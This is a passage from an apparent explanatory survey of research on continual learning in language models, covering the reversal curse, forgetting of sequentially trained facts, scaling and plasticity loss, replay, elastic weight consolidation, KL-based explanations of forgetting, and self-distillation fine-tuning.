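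Models can also fail on questions in the trained direction. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each giving a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, the models memorised the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, each worded differently and with the sentences shuffled, they answered 96.6% correctly.

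To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li tried to predict each person's details from the network's internal state right after it processed the name. With one biography per person, they could predict the employer only about 2% of the time. The model had tied the employer to the details that came before it, roughly as "born on 2 October 1996 and went to MIT, so works at Meta". With five shuffled biographies per person, they could predict nearly every detail from the name alone, because the model could no longer rely on a fixed order.

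Varied wording makes a fact easier to retrieve in the direction the model was trained on. Allen-Zhu and Li's questions always went in that direction, from the person to the detail. In the reversal experiments, 30 wordings per fact didn't help with the opposite direction, because all of them kept the name and description in the same order.

Allen-Zhu and Li also found that the timing of the questions matters. When they mixed questions about half the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. They concluded that fine-tuning is often too late to fix badly stored facts.

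### The same facts in context

Models usually do better with facts they can read in context than with facts they were trained on. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. When asked about fictitious celebrities, the fine-tuned model scored near zero on questions that reversed the facts it was trained on, because it always chose names that had been answers in training. With the documents in its context window, the model scored almost perfectly.

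They also built a taxonomy of 110 categories and replaced its words with nonsense, so that pretraining couldn't help. A document might state that gruds are a type of abmes and that abmes are rony (dogs, mammals and warm-blooded in the original). The model then had to judge whether abmes include gruds and whether gruds are rony. In-context learning again did better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. Fine-tuning beat chance on reversals here, perhaps because the model could also infer the answer from related facts. Neither method did well on categories that had only one fact in the documents.

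Fine-tuning often worked better than putting the documents in context when the researchers used more computation to expand the training data. They had a model read the documents and write out what followed from them, then added these inferences to the fine-tuning set. In a smaller version of Gemini, fine-tuning without these inferences also did better than context on some tests, including syllogisms, so the advantage of context may depend on scale.

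### Latent learning

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, treat the reversal curse as one case of a wider failure. They argue that neural networks mostly learn from an experience only what helps with the current task. The term "latent learning" comes from early experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When experimenters later returned them to the maze hungry or thirsty, the rats rushed to the right places, so they had learned the locations before they needed them.

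Researchers trained small transformers from scratch on 4,096 codebooks, each of which translates 40 input symbols into output symbols. Some documents defined a codebook and others used it to encode a message. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in a message. The model could recite these definitions, and it could encode the unused symbols when the definition was in its context, but it scored close to zero on them otherwise. Practice at the general skill didn't help either. In another test, a model trained on 20,000 relations and the reversals of 19,800 of them still failed on the remaining 200 reversals.

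Putting the relevant training document back into the context window almost completely fixed the failures on both tests. This suggests that the hippocampus, besides protecting old knowledge, may let an animal reuse an experience for a purpose the animal didn't have at the time.

The experimenters made retrieval easy by always including the right document, which a real system would have to find. The model also had to learn how to use what it retrieved. When training included no documents showing a relation next to its reverse, retrieval raised the score on unseen reversals to only about 12%. The equivalent figure on the codebooks was about 6%.

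### Getting a stored fact into use

A reasoning model can do some of this retrieval itself by writing down what it remembers before it answers. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to recall them this way. On syllogisms, it did about as well as a model with all the documents in context. The skill carried over to a second set of facts not used in the reinforcement learning, but the benefit of adding written-out inferences to the training data did not.

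Pure reversals remained hard. When asked who swam with the mythical Kraken, the model went through the names it could recall, and what each person was known for, until one fitted. This works only if the right name comes up and the model recalls that person correctly. The model scored well below one with the documents in context. Chaudhry and colleagues suspect that the transformer and the next-token objective are both causes, and they recommend research into alternatives to each. Their experiments don't show how much each contributes, but the results with reverse training suggest that a good part of the problem comes from what the model is trained to predict.

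Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, looked inside the network for what stops models from generalizing from facts they have memorized. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on obscure biomedical and academic facts until the models could recall at least 97% of them. They then asked questions that needed two facts, such as which drug targets the gene expressed in embryos. The models answered 5% to 18% of these correctly, and larger models did only slightly better.

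Dai and colleagues then copied the network's internal representation of the key term from one layer into another while the model was answering. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on biomedical questions rose from 12% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. So the fact was in the network, but not in the middle layers that combine facts. They think it doesn't reach those layers because, once the model can recite the fact, the training error is close to zero and barely changes the weights. Adding a training term that pulls the middle layers' representation towards that of a later layer nearly doubled accuracy in two Qwen models and raised it by about a fifth in two Llama models.

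Asking the models to reason step by step also helped, especially the larger ones. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 8% to 13%, while the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 12% to 39%. Scale may therefore help models more when they reason before answering than when they have to answer at once.

### Twenty facts, one after another

A model that learned from use would have to keep adding facts to weights that earlier facts had already changed. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* by training twenty invented facts, one at a time, into Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. For each fact, they trained a new LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights before starting the next.

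One of the facts was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Repeated-statement training used the same sentence over and over in two formats. Varied-example training used 24 different examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact in some situation, and contrasts with ordinary metals.

The test questions were new. Some tested recall of the fact, some tested whether the model could apply it (for example, by cooling solid Zorvathine to make it liquid), and some also required other knowledge. One question of the last kind was whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Lenient grading gave credit for just stating the melting rule, while strict grading required the model to conclude that the vessel would melt. The difference between the two scores shows how often a model can state a fact without being able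 to use it.

After training on a single fact, the difference was 26 to 28 points with repeated statements and 3 to 4 points with varied examples. Training eight times as much on the same sentence did not consistently improve results on the harder questions. Training on 24 recall questions and rewordings, without any examples that worked out the fact's consequences, cut the difference to about 5 points, so the varied examples did not help only by containing the answers.

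The gap between the two kinds of training was much wider over the whole sequence. After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen under strict grading, while the model trained on varied examples answered 46%. On a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%. On-policy distillation, in which the model trains on its own answers with guidance from a copy that can see the fact, scored 27% to 31%.

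O'Neill and colleagues then separated the effect of how they trained a fact from the effect of how they trained the facts after it. They wrote one fact, followed it with ten others, and tested the first. They repeated this for 24 different first facts, and strict accuracy on the first fact was:

| | Ten later facts: repeated statements | Ten later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| First fact: repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
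| First fact: varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Training the later facts on varied examples raised retention of the first fact by about 38 points. How the first fact was trained made no clear difference. A developer therefore can't protect a correction just by training it in carefully, because later training can still make it unusable.

### Lost, or only out of reach?

A lack of storage capacity is unlikely to explain the forgetting. In another part of their series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, or 8 billion bits for a model of this size. Even if pretraining had filled that capacity, twenty sentences would take up only a tiny fraction of it.

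The model also retained part of what it had learned about the forgotten facts. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the probability that the model gave to a plain statement of each fact. With repeated statements, the model ended up failing every question about a fact in 54 cases, where a case is one fact in one of three runs. In the median case, the statement's log-probability kept 69% of its original rise. Most of the wrong answers, 225 out of 327, contained material from a fact trained in later. The repetition seems to have taught the model to bring up recent facts whatever the question.

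This evidence is suggestive but indirect. The trace comes from a single sentence per fact, and some of it could reflect the model adapting to sentences of that kind. O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover the lost facts from the weights.

They also tried to stop the updates from interfering with each other. In LoRA's update BA, the matrix A determines which directions in the layer's input the update responds to. A method called O-LoRA adds a penalty to the training error,

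λ × Σ ‖AᵢAₖᵀ‖²,

summed over all earlier updates i. It is zero when the new update k responds only to directions at right angles to those of every earlier one. The penalty cut the measured overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. Accuracy on the harder questions about earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to count as an improvement. The overlap was tiny to begin with, so there was little for the penalty to remove. Whatever makes one fact displace another, it is probably not that their updates respond to the same directions.

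Some of the loss was damage to the model's general ability. After training on twenty facts with varied examples, its average score on a small set of maths, knowledge and formatting questions had fallen from 81% to 62%. Such damage may be largely avoidable. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) cut the average loss of general ability from 28.1 to 2.4 points by also training the model on its own earlier answers to ordinary instructions.

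### How far better data goes

The rise from 1% to 46% came from changing only the training examples, which is good evidence that a large part of the problem doesn't require a new architecture. The 46% also somewhat understates what the model learned from varied examples, because it answered at least one question correctly about all but three of the facts.

For twenty facts, training the weights still worked much less well than a short notes file would have. When O'Neill and colleagues put the facts back into the prompt of the same, somewhat damaged model, it got 77% of the application and combination questions right, against about 46% from its weights.

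The comparison also doesn't show exactly why varied examples help. Training repeatedly on one sentence changes the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting, so some of the benefit may come from smaller updates. Most of the facts also contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining, which may make them harder to retain than a fact that contradicts nothing, such as the name of a test database.

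The experiment was also severe because each round of training covered one new fact and none of the old ones. Mixing in the old facts, as McClelland and colleagues did in their penguin experiment, might have prevented some of the loss. A developer who retrains a model every night could do this by including last week's corrections with today's. O'Neill and colleagues ran the full sequence only on the 4-billion-parameter model, so we can't tell from their figures whether a much larger model would need the old facts mixed in.

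## Do larger models forget less and stay able to learn?

If a bigger model would have kept the earlier facts usable in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, developers could wait for scale to solve the problem. Early evidence that size matters came in 2022, when Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues reported in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* that making a network wider reduces forgetting by a surprisingly large amount. For pretrained models, though, two well-known studies appear to contradict each other.

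### Two studies that seem to disagree

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, mostly tested image classifiers. They pretrained transformers of three sizes on about 14 million labelled images. They then fine-tuned each one to tell apart aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and after that to tell apart dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. While learning the second task, the smallest model (5.7 million parameters) lost about 6.5% accuracy on the first, while the largest (86.7 million) lost less than 0.5%.

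Larger networks forgot less only if they had been pretrained. When Ramasesh and colleagues trained ResNets, an older kind of image network, from scratch on the same two tasks, the large ones forgot about as much as the small ones. Pretrained ResNets forgot less even when their training on the first task was stopped early, so that they began the second no more accurate than those trained from scratch. One likely reason is that pretrained networks represent different categories with less overlap, and larger pretrained networks have less overlap still. Pretraining gave these networks the reduction in overlap that early remedies for forgetting had to produce by design.

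Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found the opposite trend. They fine-tuned BLOOMZ language models with 1.1 to 7.1 billion parameters on five writing tasks in a row, such as simplifying a text and composing a headline. After each task they tested general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Their forgetting score is the average, over all tests and all five stages, of

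(starting accuracy − accuracy now) ÷ starting accuracy.

On general knowledge, the score rose steadily with size, from 9.5% for the smallest model to 18.4% for the largest.

Much of this comes from the models' starting scores. Most questions on the knowledge test have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The smallest model fell from 27.2% to 23.8% and the largest from 33.1% to 25.6%. Both ended close to guessing, but the smallest had started only about two points above it. The largest model also lost more on the other tests, but it still finished ahead of the smallest, by 49.2% to 42.0% on reasoning and 33.1% to 27.3% on reading, so it was still the best choice for someone who had to train a model on all five tasks.

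The two teams also measured the loss of different things. Ramasesh and colleagues mainly tested whether a model kept its first fine-tuning task, while Luo and colleagues tested what it had learned before any fine-tuning. When Ramasesh and colleagues tested the pretraining task, they found much bigger losses. Fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers cut the largest transformer's accuracy on the original categories, of which there are about 26,000, from 47.7% to 30.2%, and the smallest one's from 27.2% to 0.9%. Guessing among that many categories scores practically nothing, so the test can measure large losses. The larger transformer clearly retained more. The ResNets, however, lost over 99% of their accuracy at every size, so a sufficiently different new task can outweigh the benefit of scale.

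A model's earlier training can also affect forgetting more than its size does. LLaMA and Alpaca both have 7 billion parameters, and Alpaca is LLaMA fine-tuned on varied instructions. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, LLaMA's forgetting score on general knowledge was 34.6% and Alpaca's was 18.1%. This difference is larger than the one between the smallest and largest BLOOMZ models.

### What a larger model buys

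Later studies mostly avoid the guessing problem by measuring how much worse a model gets at predicting its pretraining text. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, did this for models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on twelve kinds of text. On scientific papers, the smaller models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, while the larger ones kept more of it. The rise in prediction error followed the formula

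rise = A × D^β ÷ ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of different tokens of new text, and p is the share of old pretraining text in the mix. The other letters are constants, fitted separately for each kind of text.

The exponent α is positive for all twelve kinds of text, so larger models forget less. It ranges from 0.32 for web pages to 0.81 for old books. With no old text in the mix, making a model ten times larger therefore divides the first term by about 2 for web pages, 4 for program code and 6.5 for old books.

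The formula also shows that increasing a model's size is an inefficient way to reduce forgetting. For program code, B is 1,512, so making 1% of the mix old text reduces forgetting as much as multiplying the number of parameters, N, by about 16. The constant E, about 0.05, remains at any size, though Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), not to a lack of capacity. Kalajdzievski's *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) gives an earlier law based on the number of parameters that LoRA trains and the number of update steps. That law came from a single base model, so it can't be used to tell how much a larger one would forget.

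Bethune and colleagues pretrained every model on 100 tokens per parameter. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied this ratio. They pretrained a 6-million-parameter model on English and Spanish, then trained it further on Spanish while penalising changes to its other predictions. After pretraining on 20 tokens per parameter, the model could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English. After 17,000 tokens per parameter, it could do so only by getting worse at English. Among models of different sizes that had reached the same pretraining error, the larger ones forgot less.

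Marek and colleagues explain both results by spare capacity. On this account, a small model trained on an enormous amount of text has little capacity left, so new material has to displace old. The small models that companies train on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, to make them cheap to run, would therefore be among the worst to keep updating. Scaling can also help or hurt, since more parameters add capacity and more pretraining data uses it up. Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, and even there, rehearsing old material reduced forgetting much more than extra size did.

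Spare capacity may also help with lessons that come up rarely. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, suggest that a larger model keeps part of what it learned from a rare task and builds on it the next time, while in a small model, updates from common tasks undo the lesson before the task appears again. They added a comparison task to the training data in bursts and found that longer gaps between bursts worsened learning, even though the total amount of practice was the same. A correction that matters once a month is a rare task, so this is evidence in favour of scale.

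But a better pretrained model doesn't automatically forget less. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) used a pretraining method that finds weights where small changes do little damage, away from the "weight cliffs" French described. Their models were no better than ordinary ones at predicting pretraining text, and sometimes worse, yet they forgot less for the same amount of new learning. This advantage did not shrink as the models grew, so at the sizes tested, scale was not a substitute for the method.

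### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning new things, which is called plasticity loss. If a developer trained corrections into a model's weights every night, the model might need more training to learn the five-hundredth correction than the first, or might never fully learn it, even if the model had forgotten nothing.

Researchers have known of the problem for over two decades. The best-known modern demonstration is a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues. Its experiments with images of handwritten digits showed that networks tend to lose plasticity after long training on changing data, and that smaller networks lose it sooner, according to *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026). Dohare and Sutton's group also developed continual backpropagation,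 the algorithm behind Sutton's optimism about forgetting. It tracks how active each unit is during training and periodically gives the least active ones new random weights, so the network always has some units that are ready to learn. This changes the training procedure but not the network's architecture.

Continual backpropagation targets inactive units, which are one of several suspected causes of a network losing its ability to learn. A unit whose output stays near zero adds almost nothing to what its layer computes, so a layer with many such units has less usable capacity than its size suggests.

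Attention can go wrong as well. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head divides its attention among the earlier tokens. A "collapsed" head puts nearly all of it on a few tokens whatever the text, and a "lazy" head spreads it almost evenly, so that it does little more than average everything. Researchers detect both with the entropy of the attention weights,

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share that goes to token i. Entropy is low for a collapsed head and high for a lazy one.

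Weights also tend to grow during long training. Transformers rescale the signals between layers, so doubling all the weights in a layer may hardly change what it computes. But an update of a given size changes larger weights by a smaller fraction, so it affects the layer's behaviour less and learning slows.

Early training can hold back later learning even after the network has forgotten most of what it learned early on. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, first trained small image networks on pictures with random labels, then trained them on the real task for four times as long. By the end, narrow networks had forgotten most of the random labels but were still worse at the real task than identical networks trained on it throughout. The difference almost vanished in wide networks.

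Harwani and Zheng also report that the effect persists in language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters when the training data grows with the model, but this evidence is weaker. They compared models trained first on English with models trained first on code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and tested them all on English. The English-first models were trained on more than twice as much English overall, and that difference may explain some of the gap. The billion-parameter model also seems unlikely to have been short of capacity, since it was trained on only about 1.4 bytes of text per parameter.

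### Eight languages and a Vietnamese test

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues at the AI company Zyphra ran the most direct test of whether scale prevents plasticity loss in language models. They trained eight GPT-style transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian. The researchers repeated this cycle with fresh text, for up to 48 cycles.

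After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and then discarded it, so Vietnamese was always new to the model. They measured the area under the prediction error curve during this training, which is smaller when a model learns faster. They also restarted the optimiser, the part of the training program that keeps running averages of past updates, at every change of language. Any decline in learning speed should therefore come from the weights, not from stale averages.

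At first, reading other languages generally made Vietnamese easier to learn, particularly for the larger models. The 314-million-parameter model's score improved by more than 1.5%. Eventually every model passed a best point and began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues call this point the onset of plasticity loss and fitted it with the law

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269,

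where T is the number of 5-billion-token language blocks and P is the number of parameters. The last column below applies their law to each model.

| Parameters | Measured onset, in blocks | Tokens read by then | Onset according to the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 billion | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 30 billion | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 80 billion | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 90 billion | 25 |
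| 53 million | 54 | 270 billion | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 billion | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 billion | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 billion | 138 |

A model can still learn after onset. The 27-million-parameter model passed its best point after 80 billion tokens, but it took 320 billion before it learned Vietnamese more slowly than after the first cycle. The effect was small enough that differences between the languages often hid it, so the team had to smooth the curves to locate each onset.

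The three smallest models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese even when trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages instead of switching between them, and the smallest again declined first. The 27-million-parameter model took 475 billion tokens to fall below its starting level, but this isn't strictly comparable with the 320 billion because the starting levels come from different points in training. Ordinary pretraining may therefore have the same effect if it goes on long enough.

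None of the suspected causes explained the results. In the 53-million-parameter model, over 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive, but the 12-million-parameter model deteriorated most, even though its inactive units did not keep increasing. The average weight in the 106-million-parameter model shrank for twelve cycles while its learning got worse. In some models, whole attention layers collapsed or became lazy, sometimes before the decline and sometimes after it, and one of these layers later recovered.

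### How much delay does a tenfold larger model buy?

According to the law, a model with ten times as many parameters would begin to lose plasticity after about 6.7 (10^0.8269) times as much data. A model with 100 million parameters would reach that point after about 54 blocks, or 270 billion tokens, and one with a billion parameters after about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. If a developer also trained the larger model on ten times as much data, the increase in data would outpace the delay. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale alone can't prevent plasticity loss.

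The evidence is stronger for a delay than for diminishing returns. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10, so a tenfold larger model could easily multiply the delay by anywhere from 5.3 to 8.5. An exponent of 1, which would make the delay grow in proportion to size, is less than two standard errors away. The power law predicted held-out points better than the three other curves tested, but eight points are not many, and the law fits some of them poorly.

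Some evidence supports the law beyond 314 million parameters. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues in which billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, while 7-billion-parameter models showed no consistent sign of this at 2 trillion. The law predicts onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for the smaller models and about 9 trillion for the larger ones. The match is loose, because the two sets of experiments trained and tested their models differently.

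Extrapolating to frontier models is much riskier. For a trillion parameters, the law puts the onset of plasticity loss at roughly 540 trillion tokens, far beyond the 20 trillion or so that compute-optimal training would use. If that were right, plasticity loss would not threaten ordinary pretraining at that size. But a trillion parameters is more than 3,000 times the size of the largest model in the experiment, and changing the exponent by one standard error changes the estimate nearly threefold. The estimate also assumes that the training recipe doesn't matter, although other work has found that pulling the weights more strongly towards zero during training preserves plasticity. Nobody has shown that the law holds for frontier models or for the reinforcement learning that follows their pretraining.

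For a model that learns from use, it matters whether plasticity declines with the amount of text or with the number of updates. Every block in the language cycle had 5 billion tokens, so the two increased together and the law is consistent with either. If the amount of text matters, a user who produces a million tokens a day would need almost 5,000 years to reach the 1.8 trillion at which a billion-parameter model starts to decline, although pretraining would already have supplied part of that total. If the number of updates matters, the same point comes after 360 updates, or less than a year of nightly updates. The decline under steady training suggests that the amount of text matters, but it doesn't show that thousands of small updates would be safe.

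## Can better training methods add skills without erasing old ones?

Larger models forget less, but Bethune and colleagues found that mixing a little of the original training text into later training can help as much as making the model many times larger. How a developer trains a model may therefore matter more than its size. Better training methods also don't require a new architecture, so a developer can use them on any existing transformer.

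### Rehearsing old data and protecting old weights

Replay means keeping some data from earlier tasks and mixing it into the training for the next one. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) limits the stored data to a fixed fraction of the new dataset's size. At 5%, a developer with 10,000 new examples adds at most 500 old ones. Replay only works if the developer has the old data. A company that fine-tunes another developer's open model usually doesn't have the model's pretraining text, and privacy rules may stop it from keeping its own customers' sessions.

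In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation, which replaces the old data with a record of which weights matter. When the model has learned a task, the developer estimates how important each weight is to it. Later training then adds a penalty for moving the important ones:

penalty = λ/2 × Σ Fₖ × (θₖ − θₖ*)²

Here θₖ is the current value of weight k, θₖ* is its value at the end of the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fₖ, the weight's Fisher information, is the average squared rate at which the log-probability of an output changes as the weight changes. With λ at 1, moving a weight 0.1 away from its old value adds 0.5 to the penalty if Fₖ is 100, but only 0.005 if Fₖ is 1, so new learning mostly changes weights that have little effect on the old task.

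Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, explain that this is hard to do with large models because estimating F takes extra passes through the network and the developer has to store a value for every weight. Their version uses fewer resources and protects the weights that changed most while the model was learning earlier tasks. It reduced forgetting at all three model sizes they tried.

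Any penalty on changing a model's weights protects its behaviour only indirectly, because a small change to some weights can damage the outputs far more than a large change to others. More recent work therefore measures the change in behaviour directly.

### How far has the model moved?

The usual measure is KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler. For a model π₀ before training and π after it,

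KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) × ln[π₀(y) ÷ π(y)],

where the sum covers every possible output y. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if the new model rarely produces what the old one often produced.

Suppose the coding agent from the Monday example can correctly run tests on the test database with either a command-line option or a settings file, but sometimes uses the live database by mistake. The invented figures below compare two ways of training it.

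| | Option | Settings file | Live database | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Trained on its own correct attempts | 72% | 24% | 4% | 0.18 |
| Trained to copy a colleague who uses the settings file | 4% | 92% | 4% | 1.64 |

The last figure is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.04) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.92) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.04), or 1.625 − 0.305 + 0.322. Both trained agents are right 96% of the time, but the one that copied a colleague has moved about nine times as far from its original behaviour. For the same agent, KL(π ‖ π₀), which reverses the order of the two models, is 1.23.

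### RL's Razor

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that how far training moves a model from its original behaviour predicts how much the model forgets, even when that distance is measured only on the new task. It also argues that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning on demonstrations because, among the possible solutions to a new task, it tends to find one close to the model's original behaviour.

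Researchers compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with each method, using different settings, and compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left scores on older tasks almost unchanged. Fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing old abilities. The difference was greatest in maths, where even a small gain from fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in older skills.

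The two methods minimise different quantities:

- Fine-tuning: −E[log π(y | x)], where the answers y come from the demonstrations.
- Reinforcement learning: −E[A(x, y) × log π(y | x)], where the answers y come from the model itself.

The advantage, A, is positive for answers that score better than the model's other attempts at the same question, and negative for those that score worse. So reinforcement learning differs from fine-tuning in two ways. It trains on the model's own answers, which makes it on-policy, and it learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested these differences separately on the chemistry questions and found that using the model's own answers reduced forgetting. A version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers caused about as little forgetting as the full version, while a method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much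 as fine-tuning.

The database example shows why this might be. An agent that practises on its own attempts already uses the command-line option three times as often as the other correct method, and training reinforces both in that ratio. The paper proves an exact version of this. If a developer samples answers from a model and discards the wrong ones, the remaining distribution is closer to the original, in KL(new ‖ old), than any other distribution that gives only correct answers.

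To test the role of KL more directly, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained a small network to recognise both clothing and handwritten digits. They then trained it further on the digits alone, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even one and any odd digit for an odd one. A curve based on KL measured on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Change in the weights accounted for 34%, or 58% when weighted by Fisher information as in elastic weight consolidation. They also identified the acceptable labels closest to the network's original answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

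This last result suggests that reinforcement learning limits forgetting by producing training examples close to what the model would have done anyway, and that it has no other special protection. In the language models, KL accounted for 71% of the variation, so other factors matter too. Nobody knows why a shift on one task damages others.

### Does training on the model's own answers matter?

Luo, Wang and colleagues think earlier tests understated how much reinforcement learning causes models to forget. Some used datasets two to seven years older than the model, so its pretraining may have included similar material, making the tasks easier to retain. When they trained vision-language models on five newer tasks in a row, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, reinforcement learning caused catastrophic forgetting.

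They also prove a limit on the damage:

loss of average reward on the old task ≤ B × √(H/2 × KL),

where B is the range of possible rewards and H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens. The KL here is an average over the *old* task's questions. KL on the new task can replace it only if the two tasks are similar. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal use the new task for a practical reason, because nobody can list everything a large model already knows how to do. Their rule may therefore work for related skills and fail for distant ones.

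*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a more direct challenge. The researchers trained small models to match the next-token probabilities of larger ones. They varied which model wrote the practice answers and kept everything else the same. In their main experiments, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the average score on older benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at a low learning rate. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, and which model had written the answers made little difference. Training on its own answers did help the small model generalise to harder versions of an arithmetic task.

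These results conflict less than they seem to. The teacher in this experiment belonged to the same model family as the student, so its answers were probably fairly close to the student's. A low learning rate also keeps the model from changing much. Both studies are compatible with the advice to stay close to the model's original behaviour, and on-policy training is one way to do that. On-policy training may be more useful when the alternative is training on a human expert's answers that look nothing like the model's.

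How far a model drifts from its starting point doesn't fully explain how much it forgets, though. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models drifted equally far by another measure, but the one trained on its own outputs retained 95% of its earlier performance, while the one fine-tuned on fixed examples retained 83%. Size also helps. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that models became less safe and helpful as their KL divergence from the starting point grew, but larger models lost less.

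### A model as its own teacher

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and often a developer has only examples of good ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the model's in-context learning to turn those examples into on-policy training. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), works like this:

1. The model, acting as the student, answers a question without help.
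2. A copy of the model, acting as the teacher, sees the question and an expert's answer. It gives its own probability for every possible next token at each point in the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Training reduces the divergence KL(π(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c)), where x is the question and c is the expert's answer. In practice, swapping the order of the two distributions worked better. Applied to Monday's correction, this method would use the agent's behavior when it can see the correction to train it to behave the same way when it can't.

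The teacher has to be good at the task without being too different from the student. On a tool-use test, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 42% of problems alone and 100% when it was shown an expert's answer. The model shown the answer acted as the teacher, and its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the experts' answers.

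When this Qwen model learned tool use, science and medicine one after another, it kept its earlier skills with SDFT but lost them with ordinary fine-tuning. SDFT also helped the model learn new facts. After SDFT training on questions about natural disasters in 2025, it got every detail right on 89% of test questions, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning and 9% after further training on the source articles. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98% with SDFT and 80% with ordinary fine-tuning.

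The model was trained on these facts together. When O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on facts one at a time, a similar kind of self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples. So SDFT has not solved the problem of adding facts one after another.

SDFT improves with scale because it depends on how well the teacher learns from context. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it did worse than fine-tuning on the science questions, but it did better by 4 points with 7 billion parameters and by 7 points with 14 billion. This supports the optimists in one respect, since better in-context learning could also improve weight updates. However, SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as much training time.

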